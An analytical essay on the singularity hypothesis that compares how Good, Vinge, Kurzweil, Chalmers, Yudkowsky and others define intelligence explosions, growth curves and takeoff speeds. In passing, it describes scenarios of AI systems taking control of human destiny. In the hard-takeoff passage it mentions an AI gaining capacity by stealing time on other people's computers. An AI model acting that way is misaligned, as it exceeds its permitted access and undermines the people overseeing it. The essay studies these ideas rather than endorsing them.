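# The singularity hypothesis: stating it fairly, and what an order of magnitude of intelligence means

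## The hypothesis and the words used to state it

The singularity hypothesis is a claim about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. In its best-known version, AI systems become able to improve their own design, the improved systems are better at making further improvements, and machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human intelligence and changes the course of human history. Writers on the subject call this growth an intelligence explosion and the mechanism behind it recursive self-improvement. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the hypothesis since the 1960s, and much of the argument has been about what it means.

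### The argument of 1965

Most later versions go back to a few sentences by a British statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The bulk of the paper concerns something else, a theory of how the brain handles meaning. Good thought that the builders of a very intelligent machine would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both, and he guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument for the explosion runs roughly like this:

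1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it exceeds even the cleverest human, by a wide margin, at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those better machines are ultraintelligent too, so they can design machines that are better again, and the step repeats.

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would be left far behind. In his view, people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

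Step 3 has a gap, because a machine could out-design every human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. David Chalmers closes this gap in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis from 2010, by pointing out that humans designed the first machine. Its design is therefore one that humans can produce, so if the machine can beat the best human design, it can also beat its own. The same reasoning applies to the next machine if it is a better designer than its predecessor.

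The "if" matters because the definition guarantees only that the first machine is better than human designers. For its successors, one has to assume that each more intelligent machine is also a better designer of machines. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts the hypothesis, makes a similar point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He thinks that proponents of the hypothesis confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. He gives the example of speech recognition systems, which became much better at recognising speech but did not improve deep learning, the technique behind them. Human researchers had to do that. The distinction seems to me stronger than the example, since nobody built speech recognisers to do research.

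The machine in Good's definition surpasses humans at research, so the objection is weak against the first round and stronger against later ones.

Even if every step of the argument holds, progress can stall. Walsh supposes that each generation improves by only half as much as the last. If the first machine starts at 1 and the successive gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but none ever reaches 2. The premises of 1965 support an endless series of improvements. An explosion also requires the gains to stay large enough and come quickly enough, and the 1965 passage contains no argument that they will.

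### Quantity, acceleration, discontinuity

Other authors have applied the word "singularity" to economic output, computing power per dollar, and the flow of energy through physical systems. In their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays for and against the idea, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) looked for what all these accounts share. They chose two features, acceleration and discontinuity, and counted a text as part of the subject if and only if it had both. By acceleration they meant growth in "some quantity". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) lists that quantity separately, which gives the scheme its usual three parts: a quantity, its accelerating growth, and a discontinuity in human history that the growth leads to.

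Each part leaves much open. The quantity could be one of several things, and someone can accept that computations per dollar are accelerating but deny that intelligence is. The word "accelerating" does not specify how fast the growth is, how long it lasts or how to measure its rate. A discontinuity could be an event of a few hours or a period of years, and Eden and colleagues allow for both.

The word "singularity" does not make the hypothesis much clearer. Eden and colleagues trace its modern use to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function ceases to have a well-defined finite value. Eden and colleagues think most writers have instead had black holes in mind, with an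 event horizon past which nobody outside can see. On that picture, the discontinuity is partly a limit on human foresight, which could occur without machines taking over the direction of history, or the reverse.

Four years later, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) gave a somewhat different list of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden explains in a footnote that the earlier definition had taken superintelligence for granted. Some people accept only part of this list. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier increases in complexity. Eden also warns against confusing two futures that are both called the singularity, one in which AI systems become superintelligent and another in which humans enhance their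 own minds. The 1965 argument and Thorstad's critique concern only machines.

### Orders of magnitude and kinds of growth

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity that grows by two orders of magnitude becomes a hundred times as large. The phrase is common in this literature. In Thorstad's description of the hypothesis, self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and Walsh uses much the same words. Eden writes of minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, and in the same sentence expects IQ scores to become meaningless for them. Read literally, these are claims about ratios, so they require a scale on which "ten times as intelligent" means something. This section assumes for now that such a scale exists.

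"Growth rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains in a given time, or relative growth, the percentage it gains. In Thorstad's illustration, going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, because both are doublings, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3, because both add one unit. Most people who quote a growth rate mean relative growth.

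Walsh contrasts 2^t, which grows exponentially, with 1/(1 − t), which grows hyperbolically and has no finite value at t = 1. Both equal 1 at t = 0. The table below stretches the hyperbola so that it grows without bound as year 10 approaches, and adds linear growth for comparison.

| Year (t) | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.11 |
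| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 10.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 11.0 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |

The straight line gains one unit every year, so its percentage growth falls, from 100 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the tenth. The exponential doubles every year, so its absolute gains keep rising while its percentage growth stays at 100 percent. The hyperbola grows by 11 percent in the first year and by 100 percent between years 8 and 9. Exponential growth is therefore "accelerating" in absolute terms but steady in percentage terms, while the hyperbola accelerates in both.

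For nearly the whole decade the hyperbola is far behind. Halfway through, it stands at 2 and the exponential at 32, and it takes the lead only in the last four days. Its doubling times reveal the difference earlier. The hyperbola takes five years to double once, two and a half to double again, then one and a quarter, and so on. These intervals add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 10. In real data, the way to tell the two kinds of growth apart is to check whether the doubling times are getting shorter, since the level reached so far is little help.

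Chalmers relays an argument from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff that produces this pattern. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and that human-level AI systems running on those computers take over the design work. After one doubling the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the infinite series ends four years after the start. Someone who proposes a hyperbola for a real process is claiming only that growth follows the curve for a while, until it reaches some limit that the formula omits.

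Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth is both. The function 2^(t²) is super-exponential but not singular, because its percentage growth rate keeps rising but its value is finite at every date.

Exponential growth covers a wide range of speeds, as two of Thorstad's examples show. If intelligence grows by 2 percent a year, it takes about 349 years to grow by three orders of magnitude (ln 1,000 / ln 1.02). If it doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. In both cases each order of magnitude takes as long as the one before, about 116 years at the slower rate and 6.6 years at the faster one. On the hyperbola in the table, the first order of magnitude takes nine years, the second less than eleven months and the third about a month.

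Thorstad takes these figures to show that exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion. That is surely right at 2 percent a year, but the 20-year case is less clear. A thousandfold increase within two decades would be slow compared with a takeoff of hours or months, but Eden counts periods spread over decades as singularities, and 20 years is quick enough by that standard.

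The hypothesis requires growth to last as well as to be fast. Thorstad offers world population as a cautionary case. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, along a curve that economic models describe as exponential or even hyperbolic. A well-known 1960 model extended the hyperbola to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens towards a ceiling is called logistic, and early on it looks much like an exponential. A defender of the hypothesis therefore needs a reason to expect fast growth to last through several orders of magnitude, as well as evidence that growth is fast now, although the population case does not show that machine intelligence will flatten early.

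### Disagreement about what was claimed

Walsh and Thorstad both criticize the singularity hypothesis, but they describe it differently. Walsh says many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Thorstad says most authors have faster growth in mind, usually modeled as hyperbolic. They could both be right, since many proponents may hold the first view while most hold the second, but an objection to hyperbolic growth may not apply to a proponent who claims only exponential growth. A critic can also reject the singularity and still expect superhuman AI, as Walsh did when he predicted it within 30 or 40 years in the same article.

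Defenders also state the hypothesis in different ways. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. Their claim is weaker than the one Thorstad attacks in that it specifies no curve and no factor of a thousand, so a proof that intelligence cannot grow hyperbolically might not refute it. But it is much stronger in that it compares the machines with all of humanity together, rather than with the average human.

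Sometimes the claim shifts within a single text. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a sceptical post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, introduces the singularity as a moment when technology changes too rapidly for people to have any hope of understanding the implications. It then presents Good's 1965 argument as the essence of the theory. That argument is about machines designing better machines, and none of its steps concerns human understanding. The closest Good's paper comes is a remark in the introduction, where he declines to guess what principles later machines will devise. Showing that people would understand the change would therefore not refute the argument about design.

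Eden recalls that his group's inquiry had produced no satisfying results by 2009 because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. The following year, Eden (2010) drew up questions for a conference in Munich, and the first included the words "What exactly is being claimed?" An answer has to specify what quantity grows, how fast and how far it grows, and whom the machines are supposed to surpass before anyone can work out what evidence would count against the claim.

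## What proponents have written, from Vinge to the AI laboratories

Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis start from Good's 1965 argument but disagree about what grows, how fast and how far it grows, and how sure anyone can be that it will. An objection to one author's version may therefore not apply to another's at all.

### What grows

Chalmers credits two writers, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, with bringing the word "singularity" into wide use, and they mean different things by it. For Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essence of the event is the creation of minds more intelligent than humans. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist writing for a NASA symposium, thought that fast technological progress without such minds would only produce more riches than society could absorb. He saw four ways to create them:

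- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so close that the person using them counts as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building pure AI. Good's argument concerns only the first route, so a proof that AI systems cannot improve themselves would not rule out the other three.

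In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for *The Futurist*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. He expects people to combine their brain power with that of machines. Those who do would keep up with the machines rather than be left behind, as human intelligence is in Good's version.

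Proponents disagree on whether a faster mind is a more intelligent one. Suppose someone builds a machine that thinks exactly as a human does, but a thousand times faster. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, would count this as an intelligence explosion. Vinge calls it "weak superhumanity" and doubts that it tells us much about a stronger kind of superhumanity. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

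The difference in definitions affects how hard each claim is to defend. Loosemore and Goertzel consider the objection that an AI's own software might be too complex for it to improve, and answer that it could develop faster hardware instead. That reply works for their definition but would not work for Chalmers's, which requires machines that are better at thinking.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It uses two abilities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying ability, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. H is some ability that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it must rise when G rises far enough. If humans can build a system with more G than they have, G explodes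 and H rises too. This version requires showing that G and H go together in machines as well as in people. Chalmers finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he treats the extent of such correlations as an open question.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers gives the most explicit argument of any proponent. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as the average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to all four:

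1. People will build AI "before long".
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow, again "soon after".
4. So AI++ will arrive "before too long".

Chalmers's time spans are much longer than his phrases suggest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". He rounds this to "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He chose these figures to be conservative, and thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after". In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, though he would have been surprised if it had arrived within three decades.

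A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research, and a general lack of interest in doing it. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater. If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, premise 3 is false.

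Chalmers does list resource limits, including energy, among the defeaters. A critic who argues that the electricity will run out therefore doesn't contradict his conclusion, which applies only if it doesn't run out. The argument becomes a forecast only if one adds that no defeater will occur, and Chalmers considers defeaters the most serious obstacle. He thinks the most likely kind is that humans or machines will not want to take the next step or will prevent others from taking it.

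He gives two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Brain emulation on its own doesn't, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Developers build today's leading AI systems with machine learning, so premise 2 looks more plausible now than it would if emulation were the only way to build AI.

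Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, as in Chalmers's illustration, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough. If "within decades" means thirty years, each generation can take about seven months. The thesis doesn't determine how long a generation takes, so Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

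He considers diminishing returns the most serious threat to the thesis. He replies that small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who produced the computer, where an average person would have produced nothing of importance. This is fairly weak support, because the thesis is about gains in intelligence, and Turing's computers were very useful but not more intelligent than Turing.

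### What intelligence buys

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how much a system gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking, and whether it can keep using those gains to improve further. He treats the size of the gains as an open problem and distinguishes this process from a general speed-up in technology or the economy.

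To show why the size of the return matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that one neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the promptly released neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, and he uses k only as a label for three views of AI.

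The first, with k below 1, is the "intelligence fizzle". Each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so an AI that works on itself soon stops improving much. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's intellectual work and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

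Yudkowsky reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. In this case, an AI improves itself by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. By the time these easy gains run out, it is intelligent enough to find harder ones. Yudkowsky is known for defending this scenario, called a "hard takeoff", and the report contains a long argument for it.

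*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives self-improvement a smaller role. It describes four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at the human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI): scaling up existing systems, finding a new paradigm, combining large numbers of AI agents into collectives, and recursive improvement. All four could happen at the same time. The report defines recursive improvement broadly, to include AI systems producing better training data for their successors, which the researchers think is plausibly already happening. This feedback loop is real but much weaker than Good's, in which the machine does all the design work itself.

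Proponents also differ on when the loop begins. Loosemore and Goertzel say it begins once an AI could hold a job in an AGI research laboratory. They argue that an AI that could only run a household would not set off an explosion, because human thinking would still limit the pace of research. Chalmers allows that a system well below the human level could in principle start the process if it could improve itself, but he isn't sure such a system is possible.

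### Curves and speeds

Vinge writes of an "exponential runaway", but he also expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at ever shorter intervals. If each step raises intelligence by at least the same percentage as the last, growth is faster than exponential, so he was probably using "exponential" loosely. Kurzweil has written that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. He accepts that such growth, though faster than exponential, stays finite at every date. He thinks it will look like a rupture in history only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

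Yudkowsky gave the plainest statement of hyperbolic growth in a 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes. His argument is a short version of Solomonoff's, in which computer speed doubles ever faster. That year he also predicted a singularity by 2021. By 2013 he was asking others to help work out what the growth curve would be.

Chalmers also explains the hyperbola, but expects the laws of physics to cut it short. For him, the core sense of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not any quantity goes to infinity. Genewein and colleagues cite both Good and Chalmers for scenarios based on hyperbolic growth. That is hard to reconcile with the texts, since Good specified no curve and Chalmers says he doesn't need a hyperbolic one. Genewein and colleagues themselves think AI capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between, and that recursive improvement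 could in principle push growth above exponential. They expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape at some point that nobody can yet identify.

Thorstad writes that most authors have faster-than-exponential growth in mind, usually modeled as hyperbolic. That is therefore only partly right about these writers. Vinge and Kurzweil seem to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but few of these writers commit to hyperbolic growth. A very fast takeoff doesn't require it either. The reaction in a nuclear pile with k above 1 grows exponentially, and if an AI's intelligence doubled once a day, it would increase more than a thousandfold in ten days.

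For speed, the usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for a reading group on the book, he distinguishes three speeds:

- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years
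- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days

Bostrom doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, but he thinks people should take the other two seriously.

Vinge leans towards a fast transition. He wonders what the world will look like a month or two after the event, or even a day or two, and admits that he has only analogies to go on. He also mentions major changes within hours, but there he is citing a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Bear.

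Loosemore and Goertzel are far more permissive and would accept a climb that took a century. They compare a first AGI that needs five years to double its intelligence with one that needs two months. If those doubling times stayed constant, a thousandfold increase would take the first about fifty years and the second about twenty months. They regard this difference as fairly minor for the underlying process, but agree it would matter a great deal to governments and the public, who would have much less time to adapt to the faster climb.

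So proponents can disagree about whether the same future counts as an explosion. A century of steady improvement counts as one for Loosemore and Goertzel, but in Yudkowsky's terms it looks more like combustion. A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence explosion*, makes a similar distinction. It defines the explosion as fast, consistent returns on self-improvement over an extended period, and presents the hard takeoff as a strong version of it.

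*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the speed of AI progress with how fast human institutions can respond. It argues that, by default, events will move too fast for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. By that standard, a moderate takeoff could be too fast for institutions, since legislatures often need years to pass a law.

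### How far it goes

Proponents all describe machines that end up far ahead of humans, but they use different human benchmarks. Chalmers compares the machines with the most intelligent person, Muehlhauser and Salamon with the whole of biological humanity, and Genewein and colleagues with large organizations. Bostrom describes machine intelligence passing through several of these levels, including one where a single system is as capable as all of human civilization.

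Only Loosemore and Goertzel build orders of magnitude into their definition. They write 1H for human-level general intelligence and define the explosion as a rise to about 100H or 1,000H. They explain these figures as rates of discovery, so that in a 1,000H world an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They stop at 1,000H because they think nobody can reason sensibly about what lies beyond it. Vinge imagines a perfectly obedient servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, but as a pleasant dream rather than a forecast.

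None of these authors' arguments depends on unlimited growth. Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. They also question whether there would be a single break, suggesting that if AI keeps accelerating past the human level, people may instead live through a series of upheavals in science and technology. Vinge, by contrast, describes the singularity as a single point past which people must discard their existing models of the world.

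### How sure they are

Vinge writes that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but later in the paper he considers that it might never arrive. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because chip design would become too complex to automate. Progress didn't level off then, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. This counts against one of Vinge's reasons for doubt, but it is little evidence about whether the runaway will follow.

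Loosemore and Goertzel are the most confident of the group. They say that the step from a suitable AGI to an explosion should not be seriously doubted. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same article, where they call the uncertainty irreducible and warn against conclusions that seem too firm.

Their case consists mainly of replies to possible bottlenecks, including the worry that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. They answer that companies complain about a shortage of researchers, not about slow experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both at once. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration from additional researchers but a poor reason to expect a thousandfold acceleration, because experiments that are no obstacle today could easily become one long before that. They partly concede this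 when they say that a 1,000H system might deliver a thousand years of science in a single year, provided physical experiments don't get in the way.

The philosophers make weaker claims. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case for the hypothesis, strong enough that people should take it very seriously. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) review arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, including the singularity hypothesis, and advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than at proof or very high probability. Genewein and colleagues say only that nobody can rule out continued acceleration.

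### The claims side by side

The table leaves out confidence, which is an attitude to the claim and not a part of it.

| Author | What grows | Mechanism | Curve | Speed | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Intelligence, machine or human | Greater intelligence creates greater still, by any of four routes | "Exponential", with shrinking intervals | Perhaps days or months | Post-human era |
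| Kurzweil | Pace of technological change | Technology speeds up its own progress; people merge with machines | Super-exponential but finite | A few decades | Human life irreversibly altered |
| Chalmers | Intelligence, or a self-amplifying ability | Each system designs a better one | None required | Decades, possibly years | As far above the best human as that human is above a mouse |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | General intelligence, including speed of thought | AGI improves its design or hardware and copies itself | None given | Up to a century | 100 to 1,000 times human level |
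| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Capability | Human-level AI leads to more capable systems | None given | "Fairly rapidly" | Far beyond all of humanity |
| Yudkowsky (2013) | Cognitive ability | Reinvestment of cognitive gains | Depends on the returns | Very fast if returns are large and prompt | Vastly beyond human intelligence |
| Bostrom | Machine intelligence | AI supplies most of the effort to improve itself | For illustration only | Minutes to centuries | Beyond human civilization |
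| Genewein and colleagues | AI capabilities | Recursive improvement and three other routes | Open, possibly hyperbolic | Open | Beyond large human organizations |

Nearly every row includes the claims that systems far more capable than humans are coming or could come, and that greater capability speeds up the creation of still greater capability. Bales and colleagues summarize the hypothesis similarly, saying that human-level AI leads to rapid further progress, which ends in systems far more capable than any human. Kurzweil fits this pattern least well, because he starts from technology as a whole and expects humans to be part of what grows.

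These writers do not agree on the numbers. Only Loosemore and Goertzel include a factor of a hundred or a thousand in their definition, and they commit to no particular curve and allow a century for the increase. Vinge comes closest to predicting a takeoff within days, but he names no factor. Yudkowsky describes in the most detail how a very fast takeoff would work, but his account depends on a rate of return that nobody has measured. No row of the table combines a thousandfold increase, a faster-than-exponential curve and a takeoff of months or less.

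Someone who attacks all of these versions at once is therefore attacking a composite. Defenders can also conflate them. Loosemore and Goertzel express the most confidence in this literature, but their version would be satisfied by a hundred-year climb and a machine that only thinks faster, so their confidence doesn't support the claim of a takeoff within days.

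## A neutral statement, and the dispute over how strong it should be

A statement of the singularity hypothesis is fair if the people who hold it would accept it, if it doesn't judge whether they are right, and if it claims neither more nor less than they do. These conditions are easy to break. A critic might combine Vinge's takeoff within days with Loosemore and Goertzel's factor of a thousand, though neither text contains that combined view. Defenders can also claim too little by saying only that AI will keep improving, which hardly anybody disputes.

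### How to tell whether a statement is fair

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a well-known version of the signing test in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, and credits it to the game theorist and social psychologist Anatol Rapoport. The critic must first restate a view so clearly and fairly that its holder wishes they had put it that way. The critic must then list the points of agreement and anything they have learned from the holder before starting to criticize.

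The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test in 2011, in a post on the blog EconLog. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested a way to check. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan called this the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. It is harder than Dennett's test because the critic has to answer follow-up questions as a believer would, as well as summarize the view.

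The judges would disagree about the singularity hypothesis. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's answer to every question might pass with his readers but fail with judges who, like Loosemore and Goertzel, would accept a rise in intelligence that took a century.

These tests catch exaggeration better than dilution, because people will often endorse a version of their view that is too weak to be wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described this problem in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, a 2005 article. He used the image of a medieval castle with a bailey, pleasant land that is hard to defend, and a motte, a fortified mound where nobody wants to live. In an argument, the bailey is the interesting claim and the motte is a safe claim that sounds similar. The arguer retreats to the motte under attack and returns to the bailey when the critic has left.

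Shackel's charge applies to someone who moves between a strong claim and a weak one. Two writers who each hold one of those claims merely disagree. To guard against dilution, one can ask the critic to sign the statement too, as an accurate description of what they dispute.

### A verdict inside the definition

Thorstad's drafts show how a verdict can get into a definition. In the November 2022 working paper, written at the Global Priorities Institute, he introduced the singularity hypothesis as "a radical hypothesis about the future of artificial intelligence" and argued that it rests on "implausible" growth assumptions. In the journal version, he called it just "a hypothesis" and the assumptions "undersupported". In the abstract on the institute's website, he keeps "radical" and calls the assumptions "scientifically implausible".

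All three versions of the abstract describe the hypothesis the same way, as AI agents improving themselves and soon surpassing the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. That description states the claim, since a proponent could accept or reject each part of it. The words "implausible" and "undersupported" are part of the objection, and every version puts them in a separate sentence about what Thorstad argues.

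"Radical" is the only word in the abstract that could be read as a judgment of the hypothesis. It might mean only that the hypothesis predicts a very large change, and Vinge, who wrote of a post-human era, would have little reason to object to that. But it can also mean far-fetched, and the abstract doesn't make clear which is meant. A neutral statement can avoid the ambiguity by giving the size of the predicted change.

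The change from "implausible" to "undersupported" also softens the objection. An implausible claim is probably false, whereas an undersupported one may well be true, even though its defenders haven't given enough reason to believe it. Several other edits soften it too. Thorstad first recommended "very low credence" until better evidence arrives, and later "low credence". The journal version adds that his reasons for doubt put a burden of proof on the hypothesis's advocates but don't show that it is physically impossible. He still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but now concedes in brackets that others may disagree.

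One edit arguably strengthens the objection. The working paper calls the case for the hypothesis "surprisingly thin", which could be true even if there were no evidence against it. The journal version argues that the balance of evidence points against the hypothesis.

### Thorstad's formulation, element by element

Thorstad's full formulation is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. Under this formulation, the growth will be exponential or even hyperbolic and will continue until artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans are firmly in control of human destiny.

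Good defined his machine by its superiority at every intellectual activity, so general intelligence is the right quantity for him. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept makes sense for machines. He has some sympathy for critics who reject it, but he thinks they expect too much from that objection. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he credits Chalmers with the reply that one can run the same argument on a bundle of a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks. If scores on the bundle rose far beyond the human level at an accelerating rate, telling people that this isn't really intelligence would not reassure them much.

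That makes the formulation more generous than it looks, but it still leaves out some defenders. One of them commented on *Summary*, a post that condenses Thorstad's working paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter thinks the best arguments are closer to economics and don't depend on an analysis of intelligence. If the cost of a unit of AI research labour falls fast enough, effective research could grow hyperbolically even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. The commenter admits that this doesn't show machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but says that having orders of magnitude more intellectual labour from AI than from humans might matter almost as much in practice. In a footnote, Thorstad sets such economic claims aside as weaker, calling them contentious but deserving of serious consideration.

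The paper's definition of acceleration allows either exponential or hyperbolic growth, though Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow. He is stricter on the podcast, where he says that "accelerating" typically means super-exponential growth, which he equates with hyperbolic growth. Chalmers would not make either version a condition of his own view, because his argument doesn't require a particular growth curve.

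The orders of magnitude are harder to find in the texts. Thorstad writes that most advocates envision a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he gives two examples. One is Loosemore and Goertzel, who clearly fit because they describe a hundredfold to thousandfold increase. The other is Chalmers's AI++, which Chalmers defines by the gap between the most intelligent human and a mouse. That gap is enormous, but it is a ratio only if some scale assigns numbers to the intelligence of people and mice. Chalmers does use a factor of a hundred as an illustration. Thorstad therefore supports his claim about "most advocates" with one clear example and one that needs interpretation, and several proponents give no factor at all.

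Thorstad also describes the discontinuity in two ways. In his introduction, it is the point after which human fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. By the end of his second section, the agents are firmly in control. Good and Kurzweil could accept the first description but not the second, because Good hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, and Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines.

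### Does the growth have to be sustained?

Another reader of *Summary* asked why the growth had to be "sustained", and whether that meant for five years or a hundred. The reader thought a few days of explosive growth would be enough, and couldn't find the word in the definition Thorstad had started from.

Thorstad answered that it follows from the discontinuity. If growth accelerates only briefly, he said, the result looks like world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which is impressive but nothing like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. He considers the alternative, one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence, harder to defend. It would also mean abandoning recursive self-improvement, the traditional basis of the hypothesis.

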